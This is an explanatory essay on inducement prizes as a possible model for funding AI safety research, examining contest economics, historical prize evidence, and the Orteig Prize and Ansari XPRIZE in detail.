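# The Orteig Prize and the Ansari XPRIZE as models for funding AI safety research

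## How inducement prizes work and what economists have found

The Orteig Prize, first offered in 1919, was $25,000 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. The Ansari XPRIZE was $10 million for a privately financed craft that could carry people to the edge of space, and the team behind SpaceShipOne won it in 2004. Since at least 2017, people have proposed funding AI safety research in the same way, often citing these two prizes as precedents. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and alignment is the part of it concerned with making those systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Some AI researchers also want prizes for wider purposes. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 milestones for AI research in the public interest and discusses prizes alongside them.

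The Orteig Prize and the Ansari XPRIZE were both inducement prizes, which a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a published winning condition. Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prize, reward past achievement without a condition set beforehand. Inducement prizes are a form of pull funding, which is money paid only for results, while push funding, such as grants and salaries, is paid before the work is done.

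An advance market commitment, another form of pull funding, is a binding promise to buy a set quantity, at a set price, of a product that does not yet exist. In the best-known example, donors committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to help low-income countries buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported that manufacturers had produced three vaccines, which had reached over 150 million children and prevented roughly 700,000 deaths. It is harder to say how much invention the money prompted, because two of the three vaccines were already at or near approval when the donors signed. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was more critical, and its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) called for a close review of the scheme just as COVAX, the global purchasing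 facility for COVID-19 vaccines, was copying it.

### When a prize is better than a grant or a patent

The modern comparison of patents, prizes and research contracts starts with Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), published in the *American Economic Review*. Wright asked which of the three a funder should use when researchers know more than the funder about an invention's costs and value, and found that the answer depends on the circumstances. Maurer and Scotchmer likewise argued in *Procuring Knowledge* (2003) that one can compare such mechanisms only within a specific creative environment.

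A prize suits a funder who can state the goal but does not know which method will reach it or whom to hire. A grant-maker in that position has to guess, whereas a prize lets anyone try, including people the funder has never heard of, and the funder pays nothing for failed attempts. This only works if success is cheap to verify, since otherwise judging the entries uses up the money saved on choosing researchers. Entrants must also be able to fund their work to the end from savings, sponsors or investors.

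US government practice fits this description. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University that favors wider use of prizes, considers them a supplement to ordinary research funding, best suited to specific, measurable challenges. It counted 814 federal prize competitions between 2010 and 2020, which awarded about $243 million in all, or roughly $300,000 per competition. Federal spending on research and development over the same years was $1.3 trillion, so prizes equaled about 0.02% of that amount.

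Like a prize, a patent pays only for success, but it does so by letting the inventor charge a monopoly price, and it pays nothing for an invention that has no buyers. In *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) analyzed a reward system in which the government pays the inventor and the invention immediately enters the public domain. The difficulty is working out how much to pay. They preferred a system that lets each inventor choose between the reward and a patent.

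Prizes also have drawbacks. When ten teams pursue the same goal, some will duplicate each other's work. Publishing a half-finished idea helps a team's rivals, so entrants have a reason to keep their work secret until the end. People without money or backers cannot enter, and many who could afford to will dislike the odds. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million is worth $100,000 on average, but few researchers who need a steady income would give up a $90,000 salary for it.

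A badly written winning condition adds another cost, because the sponsor must pay for whatever satisfies the wording. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a theoretical paper on contests in an era of AI assistance, models entrants who can put their effort into gaming the metric instead of creative work. In the model, shifting rewards toward the top ranks reduces the share of entrants who game the metric, and it raises or leaves unchanged the average performance of every type of entrant. The paper leaves open how large the total prize budget should be. Its result is for contests that rank entrants against one another, and may not apply to a prize with a fixed pass mark, where an entrant who successfully games the metric wins the whole prize.

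### The standard contest model

Economists have a simple model of how much a prize should make people spend. Suppose *n* teams compete for a prize *V*. Team *i* spends *xᵢ*, all the teams together spend *X*, and team *i*'s chance of winning is its share of the total, *xᵢ/X*. The teams are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about average winnings minus costs. Team *i* therefore chooses *xᵢ* to make

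*V·xᵢ/X − xᵢ*

as large as possible. An extra dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by *V(X − xᵢ)/X²*, and the team goes on spending until that gain has fallen to one dollar. If the teams are identical they all spend the same amount *x*, so *X = nx*, and the solution is

*x = (n − 1)V/n²* for each team, and *(n − 1)V/n* for all of them together.

If ten teams compete for a prize of 100, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth 10. Together they spend 90. With only two teams, each would spend 25, for a total of 50. Adding teams brings the total closer to the value of the prize, but the total never reaches it.

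Leverage is total spending by all entrants divided by the cash prize. It is 0.9 in the ten-team example, and in this model it is below 1 for any number of teams. Other contest rules give different totals, but the ceiling of 1 holds quite generally, because a risk-neutral team that judges its odds correctly and is free to stay out will not plan to spend more than it expects to win. The teams' chances of winning add up to at most one, so their expected winnings add up to at most *V*.

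Real prizes have far exceeded this ceiling. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) report in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* that 26 teams spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE. Its leverage was therefore above 10, while the formula gives 0.96. Something besides the cash must account for the difference.

The teams may also have wanted the fame and later sales that winning could bring. If these explain the whole gap, the formula implies that the teams valued winning at about $104 million, with the prize money making up less than a tenth. In an example described by CSET, a program called Mayhem won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, and its makers later received defense contracts of $8 million and $45 million. The teams may also have been overconfident. For overconfidence to explain the whole gap, each of the 26 teams would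 have had to put its own chance of winning at about 40 percent, when the average chance could not have been above 4 percent. Some entrants may also have enjoyed building spacecraft, or found sponsors who wanted the publicity whether or not the team won.

High leverage is often presented as a bargain for the sponsor, and it may be one, but the leverage figure doesn't measure whether the losing teams' spending was useful to society. In the ten-team example, the losers account for 81 of the 90 spent. Society benefits from that money if their designs find other uses, but if they only repeated what the winner did, most of the total spending was waste.

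### Evidence from two English societies

Individual cases cannot show how often prizes work, so Brunt and colleagues studied the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its shows between 1839 and 1939. In total, 15,032 inventions competed and the judges made 1,986 awards. The Society normally published its list of prizes a year before each show, and then tested the machines. Reapers had to cut a summer harvest on a working farm, and a purpose-built instrument measured the force needed to pull each plow. In 1877 the judges withheld the gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries, including one from the American inventor Cyrus McCormick, worked well enough. McCormick won in 1878 with an improved machine.

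The economists sorted the inventions into twelve categories and checked whether a category attracted more entries, and more British patents, when the Society had announced more prizes for it. To measure quality, they separately counted patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee. The estimates for 1856 to 1872 are the most reliable, because the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle during that period. In other years it may have put its prizes where invention was already picking up, but the pace of invention is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle by chance.

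| Change in the announced prizes | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–72 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money doubled | +7% | +12% | +1% | +1%* |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | 0%* | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% | +16% | +23% |
| One more gold medal, prize money held constant | +22%* | +11%* | +12% | +15%* |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

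The prizes had no detectable effect on patents over the full century or over the longer period from 1853 to 1880, so the evidence that they increased invention, as opposed to attendance at the contest, comes from 17 years.

Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than money. The cash was modest, at about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, and manufacturers complained that even a win did not cover their expenses. But winners could advertise the Society's mark of approval. Doubling the number of cash prizes, with their average value unchanged, brought in 23 percent more entrants, while raising the average value brought in slightly fewer. This also suggests people entered more for the award than for the money.

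This comparison is weaker than it first appears, though. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the century and tended to offer extra cash in the same categories. As the table's last row shows, most of the gold-medal estimates lose statistical significance after controlling for the cash. Adding one gold medal is also not equivalent to doubling the cash, so the percentages do not show which is more cost-effective.

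The researchers tested whether prizes merely moved inventors from one kind of machine to another by following people who entered or patented more than once. They found no significant tendency to switch toward the categories with prizes. Patenting also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they could see from the prize list what was in demand. The researchers acknowledge that the study may overstate the prizes' effect, since inventors may have patented more of what they had already invented, to protect it before showing it in public, and some may have held back finished work until the right year of the prize cycle. The study may also understate the effect, because it misses any inventions that the prizes encouraged but nobody patented.

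Their data also show that judging cost the Society more than ten times as much as it typically paid the winners. An 1878 estimate put the field trials at £2,000 a year, while cash awards over the whole century came to £13,295 in constant prices, or about £150 a show. The Society later held fewer competitions, largely because judging was so expensive.

The economic historian B. Zorina Khan has made the fullest historical case against prizes. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan 2017) examines the Royal Society of Arts in London, which supporters of prizes often cite as a model. Between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered 5,932 premiums, or prizes, and paid only about a third of them. Most of the offers attracted no claims. It offered several hundred pounds for hemp grown in the American colonies and got no applicants, even after it improved the terms. In 1795 it was still offering premiums for spinning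 wheels, decades after spinning was mechanized. It also rewarded a method of dyeing cloth "Turkey red" that turned out not to work, offered the premium again, and in 1764 rewarded another disappointing method.

Khan drew a sample of about 2,500 awards made between 1754 and 1850, and used patent records and biographies to see who had won them. The Society did not give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable generally took out a patent instead, which left the Society with the less valuable inventions. Economists call this adverse selection. Part of the problem was that the Society had difficulty knowing what to pay, as Shavell and van Ypersele's work would suggest. In 1760 it offered £10 for marbled paper, then raised the sum to £100 when potential applicants objected that the process was worth far more commercially. Few of the famous inventors of the Industrial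 Revolution won its prizes. The Society eventually gave up on inducement prizes and campaigned for a better patent system.

In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, Khan reached similar conclusions about prizes at industrial fairs in nineteenth-century Massachusetts. The winners tended to be wealthier and of higher status than patent holders, and the awards were unrelated to an invention's commercial success. In the conclusion of *Inventing Ideas* (2020), Khan partly attributes the current revival of prizes to "mythical historical evidence."

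These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two societies ran their prizes differently. The Agricultural Society tested machines in the field and let inventors keep their patents, so winners did not have to give up sales. The Society of Arts made inventors choose between a prize and a patent, and it relied on committees whose decisions its own members sometimes blamed on personal influence. Khan's evidence is strongest against prizes meant to replace a market, while the agricultural evidence supports small, frequent prizes that add to what a market already pays. Neither provides much evidence about a single very large cash award. A top Agricultural Society prize, £500 in 1858, would have been worth about £37,000 when Brunt and colleagues wrote.

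### The trouble with lists of famous prizes

Both societies left records of prizes that nobody won. Most discussions of prizes rely instead on well-known examples, which usually became well known because somebody won them.

*Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveys prizes with a well-specified technical or intellectual goal. AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours looking for such prizes and warned that it had not investigated every one that seemed to qualify. Five of the eight rows in its summary table are marked "awarded," including the one for the Orteig Prize. Two rows cover groups of prizes, each with one award and the rest still open, and the last, for a series of newspaper prizes in aviation, is marked "other." No row is marked as a prize that expired without a winner. The Society of Arts' records do include failures, and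 they show that about two-thirds of its offers went unpaid.

Even the listed successes can be doubtful. The table lists the British government's Longitude Prize of 1714, offered for a way to find a ship's position at sea, as awarded to the clockmaker John Harrison. But Khan writes that the prize was never paid out, while Brunt and colleagues say Harrison received part of the money in 1773, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

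Counting failures also requires agreement on what a failure is. CSET argues that prize competitions rarely fail, because even one with no winner can provide a benchmark for its field at modest cost. That may be true of some contests, but if unclaimed prizes also count as successes, a success rate can't help a funder choose between a prize and a grant.

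## The Orteig Prize, 1919 to 1927

The original offer of the Orteig Prize expired in 1924 without a winner or even a serious attempt, though AI Impacts lists the prize as awarded. Raymond Orteig had emigrated from France to New York as a boy and risen from waiter to owner of two hotels, where he met many French airmen during the First World War. On May 22, 1919, he wrote to the Aero Club of America offering $25,000 "as a stimulus to the courageous aviators." *The Orteig Prize* (Brady 2002) reprints the letter. Only aviators from Allied countries could win, and they could fly the route in either direction. Orteig left all other details to the club.

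No airplane of the time could fly nonstop between New York and Paris. A few weeks after Orteig made his offer, John Alcock and Arthur Brown won a prize from the *Daily Mail* by flying nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland, but New York to Paris was almost twice as far. In June 1925 Orteig renewed his offer, this time for aviators of any nationality, and put a board of trustees in charge of the award. The new terms required a heavier-than-air craft, which ruled out airships, and 60 days' notice of an attempt.

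### The engine that made the flight possible

The second offer attracted nine entrants, according to Scientific American. The prize money had not changed, so the most likely reason for the difference is that airplanes had improved. Schroeder (2004), in *The Application and Administration of Inducement Prizes in Technology*, writes that teams made little progress until the Wright company brought out its radial engine in 1926. This was the Whirlwind, an air-cooled engine of about 220 horsepower that could run for more than a day without stopping. Four of the six main crews Brady describes used Whirlwinds, including all three that reached Europe.

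The US Navy paid for much of the engine's early development. It wanted a light air-cooled engine for its own aircraft, and in the early 1920s it gave contracts to a small firm run by the engineer Charles Lawrance. The Navy then pressed Wright, a larger manufacturer, to take up the work, and Wright bought Lawrance's firm in 1923. Nobody was then building an airplane to win Orteig's money. The prize therefore drew on technology that push funding and military orders had already produced.

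### The attempts of 1926 and 1927

René Fonck, France's top fighter ace of the First World War, made the first attempt on September 21, 1926. The designer Igor Sikorsky had built him a large three-engined airplane, and a decorator had fitted out the cabin with leather panels, mahogany tables and a divan that converted into a bed. Sikorsky wanted more test flights, but his company was broke and had accepted publicity deals with oil companies, and the sponsors wanted the flight to leave before the good flying weather ended. The airplane had never flown at more than 20,000 pounds. On the day of the attempt it weighed over 28,000 and carried four men, two more than Sikorsky thought necessary. During the takeoff run a wheel tore loose and damaged the rudder, and the airplane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Fonck and his copilot escaped, but the radio operator, Charles Clavier, and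 the mechanic, Jacob Islamoff, died.

Richard Byrd, a naval officer known for his 1926 polar flight, planned to fly to Paris but never registered for the prize. His backer, the department-store heir Rodman Wanamaker, had commissioned an airplane in 1914 to cross the Atlantic. Byrd's three-engined Fokker was nose-heavy and flipped over when landing from its first test flight on April 16, 1927. Byrd broke his wrist and his pilot, Floyd Bennett, broke a leg. After the repairs, Wanamaker insisted on more tests, so Byrd was not ready to leave when the weather cleared in May.

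Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster, two Navy pilots on leave, had a three-engined airplane that Keystone built in less than six weeks and that weighed 1,130 pounds more than Davis wanted. With Fonck's crash in mind, Davis tested it with gradually increasing loads, and after the first flight on April 9 he expected the tests to take at least a month. But 17 days after that flight, he and Wooster took off on what they meant to be the final test, carrying 9,000 pounds of fuel when the most they had tried before was 5,000. The airplane could not clear a line of trees, stalled as they turned back, and crashed in a marsh, where both men suffocated in the buried cockpit. Brady does not say that sponsors hurried them, although one had offered Davis an extra $5,000 prize.

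On May 8 Charles Nungesser, another French ace, and his navigator, François Coli, left Paris for New York, flying against the prevailing wind. They had tested their single-engined biplane for 22 days, but never at full weight, because Nungesser knew a fully loaded takeoff was dangerous and preferred to risk it only once. The airplane took off, crossed the Irish coast and disappeared. Six men had now died in less than eight months, and overloading had contributed to at least four of the deaths.

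The best-tested airplane was the *Columbia*, a single-engined monoplane designed by Giuseppe Bellanca. In April Clarence Chamberlin and Bert Acosta kept it in the air for more than 51 hours, long enough for a flight to Paris. But its owner, the businessman Charles Levine, kept changing the crew, and at one point wanted to drop Chamberlin because he did not photograph well. In mid-May Levine offered Chamberlin and his new copilot, Lloyd Bertaud, a contract that would have paid them a small salary and given Levine all the proceeds. Bertaud obtained a court order grounding the airplane. Lindbergh was already over Nova Scotia when the court lifted the order.

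Lindbergh, a 25-year-old airmail pilot, had wanted to buy the *Columbia* himself. Levine agreed on a price of $15,000 but insisted on choosing the crew, so Lindbergh went to Ryan, a little-known company in San Diego, which adapted one of its mail planes in 60 days. He flew alone and without a radio, and trimmed his maps to save weight. On the morning of May 20, 1927, the *Spirit of St. Louis* took off from a muddy field on Long Island with a heavier fuel load than it had ever carried. It bounced twice and left the ground with about 800 feet of runway to spare. Lindbergh landed in Paris 33½ hours later.

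Lindbergh took much the same risk on takeoff as the men who died, so his success does not show that his method was safe. He did have an advantage over several rivals, because his backers, who were St. Louis businessmen, handled the money and left the technical decisions to him.

*Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil, 2006) uses the flight to show why a sponsor should leave the method open. Experts expected the winner to need a heavy airplane with several engines and a large crew, and a grant-maker who followed their advice would probably have funded Fonck or Byrd. The point is fair, but Lindbergh was less of an exception than this account suggests. Three of Brady's six crews chose a single engine, and the *Columbia* had already proved that such an airplane had the range.

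### How Lindbergh got the money

In *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, Diamandis (2009) presents "fly non-stop between New York and Paris" as a model of a simple, objective rule. Compliance was also easy to verify. A crowd saw Lindbergh land, and a sealed altitude recorder showed that he had not landed on the way.

Lindbergh was not eligible under the full rules, however. Brady reports that both he and the *Columbia* team had missed the deadline for giving 60 days' notice. The trustees waived the requirement at Orteig's request, and Lindbergh received the prize on June 16, 1927, at Orteig's Hotel Brevoort. The waiver was easy to justify because nobody doubted that he had made the flight, and no eligible rival had made it first.

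### What the teams spent

Lindbergh raised $15,000, including $2,000 of his own and $13,000 from his backers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lindbergh's Craft*. Ryan charged $10,580 for the airplane, including the engine and standard instruments. The prize more than covered Lindbergh's budget, but seven of the nine entrants spent more than the prize was worth, according to Scientific American.

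Accounts of the prize often put the nine teams' combined spending at $400,000, or 16 times the prize. The figure appears in Brand (2008), *Peter Diamandis, "Long-term X Prizes"*, a summary of a talk by Diamandis, who modeled the Ansari XPRIZE on Orteig's. Diamandis's 2009 paper gives no total for the Orteig Prize. Schroeder (2004) gives similar but inconsistent numbers, with a ratio of 18 to 1 in a chart and a return of 1,600 percent in the text. The second number matches the $400,000 total. None of these works lists what each team spent, so the total is best treated as a rough estimate.

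It is at least plausible. The Sikorsky and the Fokker reportedly cost about $100,000 each and the *Columbia* $25,000. Adding Lindbergh's budget brings the total for four teams to $240,000. But Byrd was not competing for the prize, and Bellanca had built the *Columbia* to demonstrate Wright's new engine, so more than half of the $240,000 went on airplanes that someone might well have paid for without the prize.

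With nine identical teams, the standard contest model predicts total spending of about $22,000, slightly less than the prize. For the teams to spend $400,000, each would have had to value winning at $450,000, or 18 times the cash prize. Levine's contract was one likely source of this extra value, since he stood to collect about $75,000 from the flight on top of the prize. He also hoped the publicity would help him win a contract to carry airmail between Chicago and New York.

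### Did the prize cause the aviation boom?

American aviation grew very quickly after the flight, and admirers of the prize often credit it for that growth. Brady writes that airlines carried 8,679 passengers in 1927 and 384,506 in 1930. The second number is about 44 times the first, an increase of more than 4,300 percent, but Brady gives the increase as 443 percent, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. In UPI's *Space Race II* (2004), Gregg Maryniak, then executive director of the X Prize Foundation, gives 5,782 passengers for 1926 and 173,405 for 1929.

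The two sets of figures fit together as a single rising series, but Brand exaggerates how quickly passenger numbers rose. Brand says they increased 30-fold within 18 months of the flight. Maryniak's figures show a 30-fold increase from 1926 to 1929, and 1929 ended 31 months after Lindbergh landed.

The early numbers were so low partly because American airlines had barely begun. Before 1925 the Post Office flew the mail in its own airplanes. The Air Mail Act of that year let it hire private companies, which gave them a steady income and made it easier for them to start carrying passengers. The Air Commerce Act followed on May 20, 1926, exactly a year before Lindbergh took off. It made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots and aircraft and for developing the national airways. Passenger traffic would probably have multiplied from such a small base even if nobody had flown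 to Paris.

The new laws also distort some of the most striking statistics. Maryniak reports that applications for pilot's licenses rose by 300 percent in 1927 and the number of licensed aircraft by 400 percent. But the Department of Commerce issued the first federal pilot's license only in April 1927, so many of the new license holders must have been people who were already flying. Brady compares the 302 airplanes that American factories built in 1921 with the 5,000 they built in 1928, but that period starts six years before Lindbergh's flight, too early to isolate the flight's effect. The price of Wright shares rose from $25 in May 1927 to $245 in December 1928, but the whole stock market was booming then.

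The months around the flight provide better evidence of an effect. Schroeder reports that airmail rose from 97,000 pounds in April 1927 to 146,000 in September, an increase of about half. New routes may explain part of it, but the timing suggests that Lindbergh's fame mattered too. Maryniak writes that a quarter of all Americans saw the *Spirit of St. Louis* in person within a year, and he argues that it persuaded them that they too could fly. People who had come to trust airplanes could then invest in, or fly with, the airlines that the mail contracts were helping to support.

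Even if the flight's fame caused much of the boom, the prize deserves only part of the credit for the flight. The economist Molly Macauley told Congress that it is hard to know whether innovations would have come without prizes, or how quickly (*Prepared Statement by Molly Macauley at a House Science Committee Hearing*). The rivals' flights provide some evidence. Chamberlin and Levine flew the *Columbia* to Germany on June 4, two weeks after Lindbergh had won, although a smaller prize for reaching Berlin was on offer. Byrd, who had never entered, flew to France at the end of June and came down in the sea off Normandy because of fog. Suitable engines were available and wealthy backers were interested, so someone would probably have flown from New York to France within a year or two even without Orteig's prize.

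The prize did turn these separate projects into a race, and newspapers followed it daily. That helped make Lindbergh famous, as did his youth and his decision to fly alone. Days before he took off, the columnist Gilbert Seldes recognized the appeal of the lone flier but thought commercial aviation depended far more on the large corporate teams, according to the Library of America (2014). Alcock and Brown had also won a prize for a nonstop Atlantic crossing, in 1919, but no comparable boom in American air travel followed. At that time there were no mail contracts for private airlines and no Whirlwind engines.

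Six people died pursuing the Orteig Prize, but others still imitated it. The pineapple grower James Dole's $25,000 race from California to Hawaii in August 1927 led to ten more deaths, by Diamandis's count.

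## The Ansari XPRIZE and the competitions that followed it

Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur trained in engineering and medicine, got the idea for the Ansari XPRIZE from Lindbergh's memoir, *The Spirit of St. Louis*. In the Stanford eCorner interview *Bluffing Millions in Financial Backing* (2008), Diamandis recalled adding up the Orteig teams' costs in the margins and arriving at $400,000, which is probably the origin of that often-repeated total. He was impressed that Orteig had attracted so much spending without backing any particular team. He had given up on the government route to space travel and thought a similar prize might spur private companies.

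XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All* says that winning required a "reliable, reusable, privately-financed, manned spaceship" that could carry three people to 100 kilometers above the Earth twice within two weeks. A team could fly one pilot, with dead weight in place of the two passengers. The three-person rule favored craft that could later carry paying customers, and the second flight tested whether the craft was reusable.

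*Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) reports that Diamandis's foundation wanted a purse large enough to interest newcomers but too small to tempt the big aerospace companies.

### Paying for the prize

Diamandis announced the $10 million prize in St. Louis on May 18, 1996, with 20 astronauts and the head of NASA on stage. He had no teams and none of the prize money. He pitched the idea to hundreds of executives, who all turned him down, many because they expected somebody to die.

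Diamandis eventually covered the purse with a "hole-in-one" insurance policy, the kind that golf tournaments buy. The foundation would pay a premium, and the insurers would pay the $10 million if anyone won before January 1, 2005. The insurers asked Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop Grumman whether they planned to compete. All three said no, so the insurers concluded that nobody would win. Diamandis agreed to pay $50,000 a month and a large final installment, and would have lost everything already paid if he had missed a month. The entrepreneur Anousheh Ansari and her family then paid the rest of the premium, and the prize was named after them.

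Diamandis put the premium in the low millions and mentioned $3 million. At that price the insurers would break even if the chance of a winner was 30 percent, so they must have thought it was lower. The policy was a bargain because the insurers had based their estimate on the field's established companies, which the purse was meant to keep out. A sponsor whose insurers judge the odds correctly would save nothing on average, since the premium has to cover the expected payout and the insurers' profit.

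In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Extraordinary Feats of an X-Man*, Diamandis estimated that the foundation's total costs over eight years, including the payout, were slightly less than $10 million. That can only be right if he counted the insurance premium and not the $10 million the insurers paid, in which case the foundation would have spent more on running the competition than on insuring it.

### SpaceShipOne

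The winning craft, SpaceShipOne, came from Scaled Composites, a small company in Mojave, California, led by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for it. A carrier airplane released SpaceShipOne at high altitude, and the pilot then fired a rocket motor and climbed almost vertically. For what Rutan called "carefree" reentry, the rear of the wings and the tail folded upward, which slowed the craft and kept it stable without precise steering.

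On June 21, 2004, the test pilot Mike Melvill barely passed 100 kilometers in a flight that did not count toward the prize. He made the first qualifying flight on September 29, reaching 102.9 kilometers. Brian Binnie made the second on October 4, reaching 112 kilometers, less than three months before the insurance expired.

The Ansari XPRIZE had little of the close racing that marked the Orteig Prize. According to Space Daily, only one of the other 25 teams, the da Vinci Project in Toronto, tried to challenge Scaled, and it never flew. Two other teams lost uncrewed test vehicles in crashes on the same day in August 2004, but nobody died in the competition.

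It is uncertain how far the prize caused the winning project. Quartz's *Paul Allen made space investment worth doing* says Rutan persuaded Allen with a design that could win the prize. But Allen's memoir, as summarized in The Space Review's *Paul Allen’s past (and future) in space*, says that although Rutan had been the first to register for the competition, he and Allen were not designing the craft to win it when they signed their agreement in 2000. The original version apparently had room for only one person. They enlarged it to carry three after the Ansari family's gift in 2002 secured the purse. Allen says this change raised the expected cost from $9 million to $19 million.

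If Allen is right, he and Rutan would probably have built a private suborbital spacecraft without the prize, though perhaps a smaller one and perhaps later. The extra $10 million they planned to spend to qualify was equal to the purse.

### The spending figures

*X PRIZE Foundation* (Hoyt and Phills, 2007), a Stanford business school case study, also puts the teams' combined spending at more than $100 million, and the foundation still uses that figure. In the Philanthropy Roundtable profile, however, Diamandis said that the teams had spent 40 or 50 times the prize, or $400 million to $500 million. That is hard to believe, because even at the lower end, the 25 losing teams would have spent an average of about $15 million each, and none of them got a crewed vehicle into space.

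Estimates of Allen's spending range from $20 million to $30 million. The best figure is probably the $28 million in his memoir, which would be more than a quarter of the $100 million total. Excluding his spending, leverage falls from about 10 to about 7.

Allen's finances also show why a team might rationally spend more than the purse. He split the $10 million evenly with Scaled, so he recovered only $5 million of his $28 million from the prize. But he also signed a licensing deal with Richard Branson's new company, Virgin Galactic, that could bring him $25 million over fifteen years, and he took a tax deduction for giving SpaceShipOne to the Smithsonian. Allen writes that he was ahead by 2006. Since the license fees were due over many years, the deduction must have covered much of the gap. Taxpayers therefore indirectly bore some of the cost of a craft that the rules required to be privately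 financed.

### Why teams entered

Luciano Kay, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied the Ansari XPRIZE and the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, using documents, questionnaires and interviews with organizers and participants. He published the research in *R&D Management* in 2011 and drew on it for his guide for government agencies. The Lunar Lander Challenge, which NASA paid for and the X Prize Foundation managed, offered $2 million for small rockets that could take off and land vertically under conditions simulating a flight on the Moon. Twelve teams took part between 2006 and 2009. Nobody won in the first two years, so the money rolled over. Two startups, Armadillo Aerospace and Masten Space Systems, eventually won all of it.

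Kay found that the cash generally covered only part of a winner's costs. Masten spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million. Some experts recommend setting a purse at a quarter to a third of the expected cost of winning, and the Ansari purse was close, at 36 percent of what Allen spent. Entrants also wanted to learn, build a reputation and prepare to sell the technology later, and Kay suggests that such motives may matter more than the money to unconventional entrants. The competitions gave volunteers, students and independent inventors a way into a field normally limited to governments and large companies.

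Armadillo's record suggests that the losers' spending was not all wasted. One of its vehicles crashed in August 2004, during the Ansari competition, and the company later won $850,000 in the Lunar Lander Challenge. But Kay's guide deals with prizes that people already regarded as successes, and asking entrants about their motives can't show what they would have built without a prize. In *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?* (2020), Kay wrote that large prizes had helped to develop space technologies, but that cancer research or climate change might need other kinds of prizes or entirely different incentives.

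The guide also covers DARPA's driverless-vehicle races, whose planners were thinking of the Orteig Prize. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for crossing a desert course, and no vehicle finished. An organizer told Philanthropy Roundtable that entrants had probably spent about $55 million, which would make leverage 55 even though nobody won the prize. But teams could use government-funded resources, so some of that spending may have been public money. A Stanford team won the $2 million prize the following year.

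Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) conducted a more systematic study, *Grand Innovation Prizes*, which covered the Progressive Automotive X Prize, a $10 million contest for commercially producible cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of gasoline. They observed the events, interviewed teams and organizers, and surveyed participants while the competition was running, then compared what they saw with economic theory and the advice of prize advocates.

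The 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, and most relied on money from their members, families and friends. Together they spent far more than the prize money, and three teams each spent more than they could have won, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). Many of those surveyed did not consider winning an important motive, and mentioned publicity, new markets and fun. Fiona Murray, who led the study, argued that economists are too quick to call the duplicated effort a waste, because a sponsor who does not know what the solution will look like benefits from seeing many novel attempts.

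The study also found that writing and enforcing the rules was harder than theorists and policymakers had assumed. The organizers had planned one class of vehicle and one race. Partway through, they split the competition into two divisions and added two more races. Murray thought that some such changes were almost inevitable, and that sponsors who budget only for the purse badly underestimate the cost of running a contest.

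In 2010 three teams shared the $10 million Automotive X PRIZE. The largest award, $5 million, went to Edison2 for a lightweight car with an ethanol-burning engine, according to Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE*. None of the three winning cars went into mass production, even though the organizers had asked for vehicles that could.

### Did the prize open up private spaceflight?

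After SpaceShipOne's success, Branson planned to sell tickets for $190,000 and carry passengers as early as 2007. In July 2007, a nitrous oxide tank exploded while Scaled was testing engine parts for the larger SpaceShipTwo, killing three employees. On October 31, 2014, SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight because the copilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the folding tail too early, while the rocket was still accelerating the craft. Alsbury died and the pilot was seriously injured. The folding tail was Rutan's main safety feature, and it had worked on both prize flights.

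Virgin Galactic flew its first commercial mission in June 2023, almost 19 years after the prize was won. According to XPRIZE, the flight reached 85.1 kilometers, below the altitude the competition required. The company made seven commercial flights in a year, then retired the spacecraft in June 2024 to concentrate on building a new model, which it planned to put into service in 2026.

XPRIZE claims a much larger effect. On its page about the competition, it credits the prize with starting a commercial space industry, which it values at $469 billion in one place and $496 billion in another, and with setting off a wave of companies that includes SpaceX and Blue Origin. But Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000 and Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, before SpaceShipOne first flew. The technical connection is also weak. Putting a kilogram into orbit takes more than 30 times as much energy as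 lifting it to 100 kilometers, and a craft returning from orbit has to get rid of that energy as heat. SpaceShipOne's design does not scale up to do either.

The prize more plausibly influenced politics and investment. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the flights encouraged Congress to write rules for private passenger spaceflight. Quartz lists the flights among a few factors that persuaded the US government to let NASA work with private companies after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. SpaceX then won a NASA contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station, which saved the company.

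In 2004 the hotel and aerospace businessman Robert Bigelow offered $50 million, five times the Ansari purse, for a private craft that could carry people into orbit twice within two months. The offer expired in 2010 without a winner. SpaceX first carried astronauts into orbit in 2020, under NASA contracts that had paid for much of the development.

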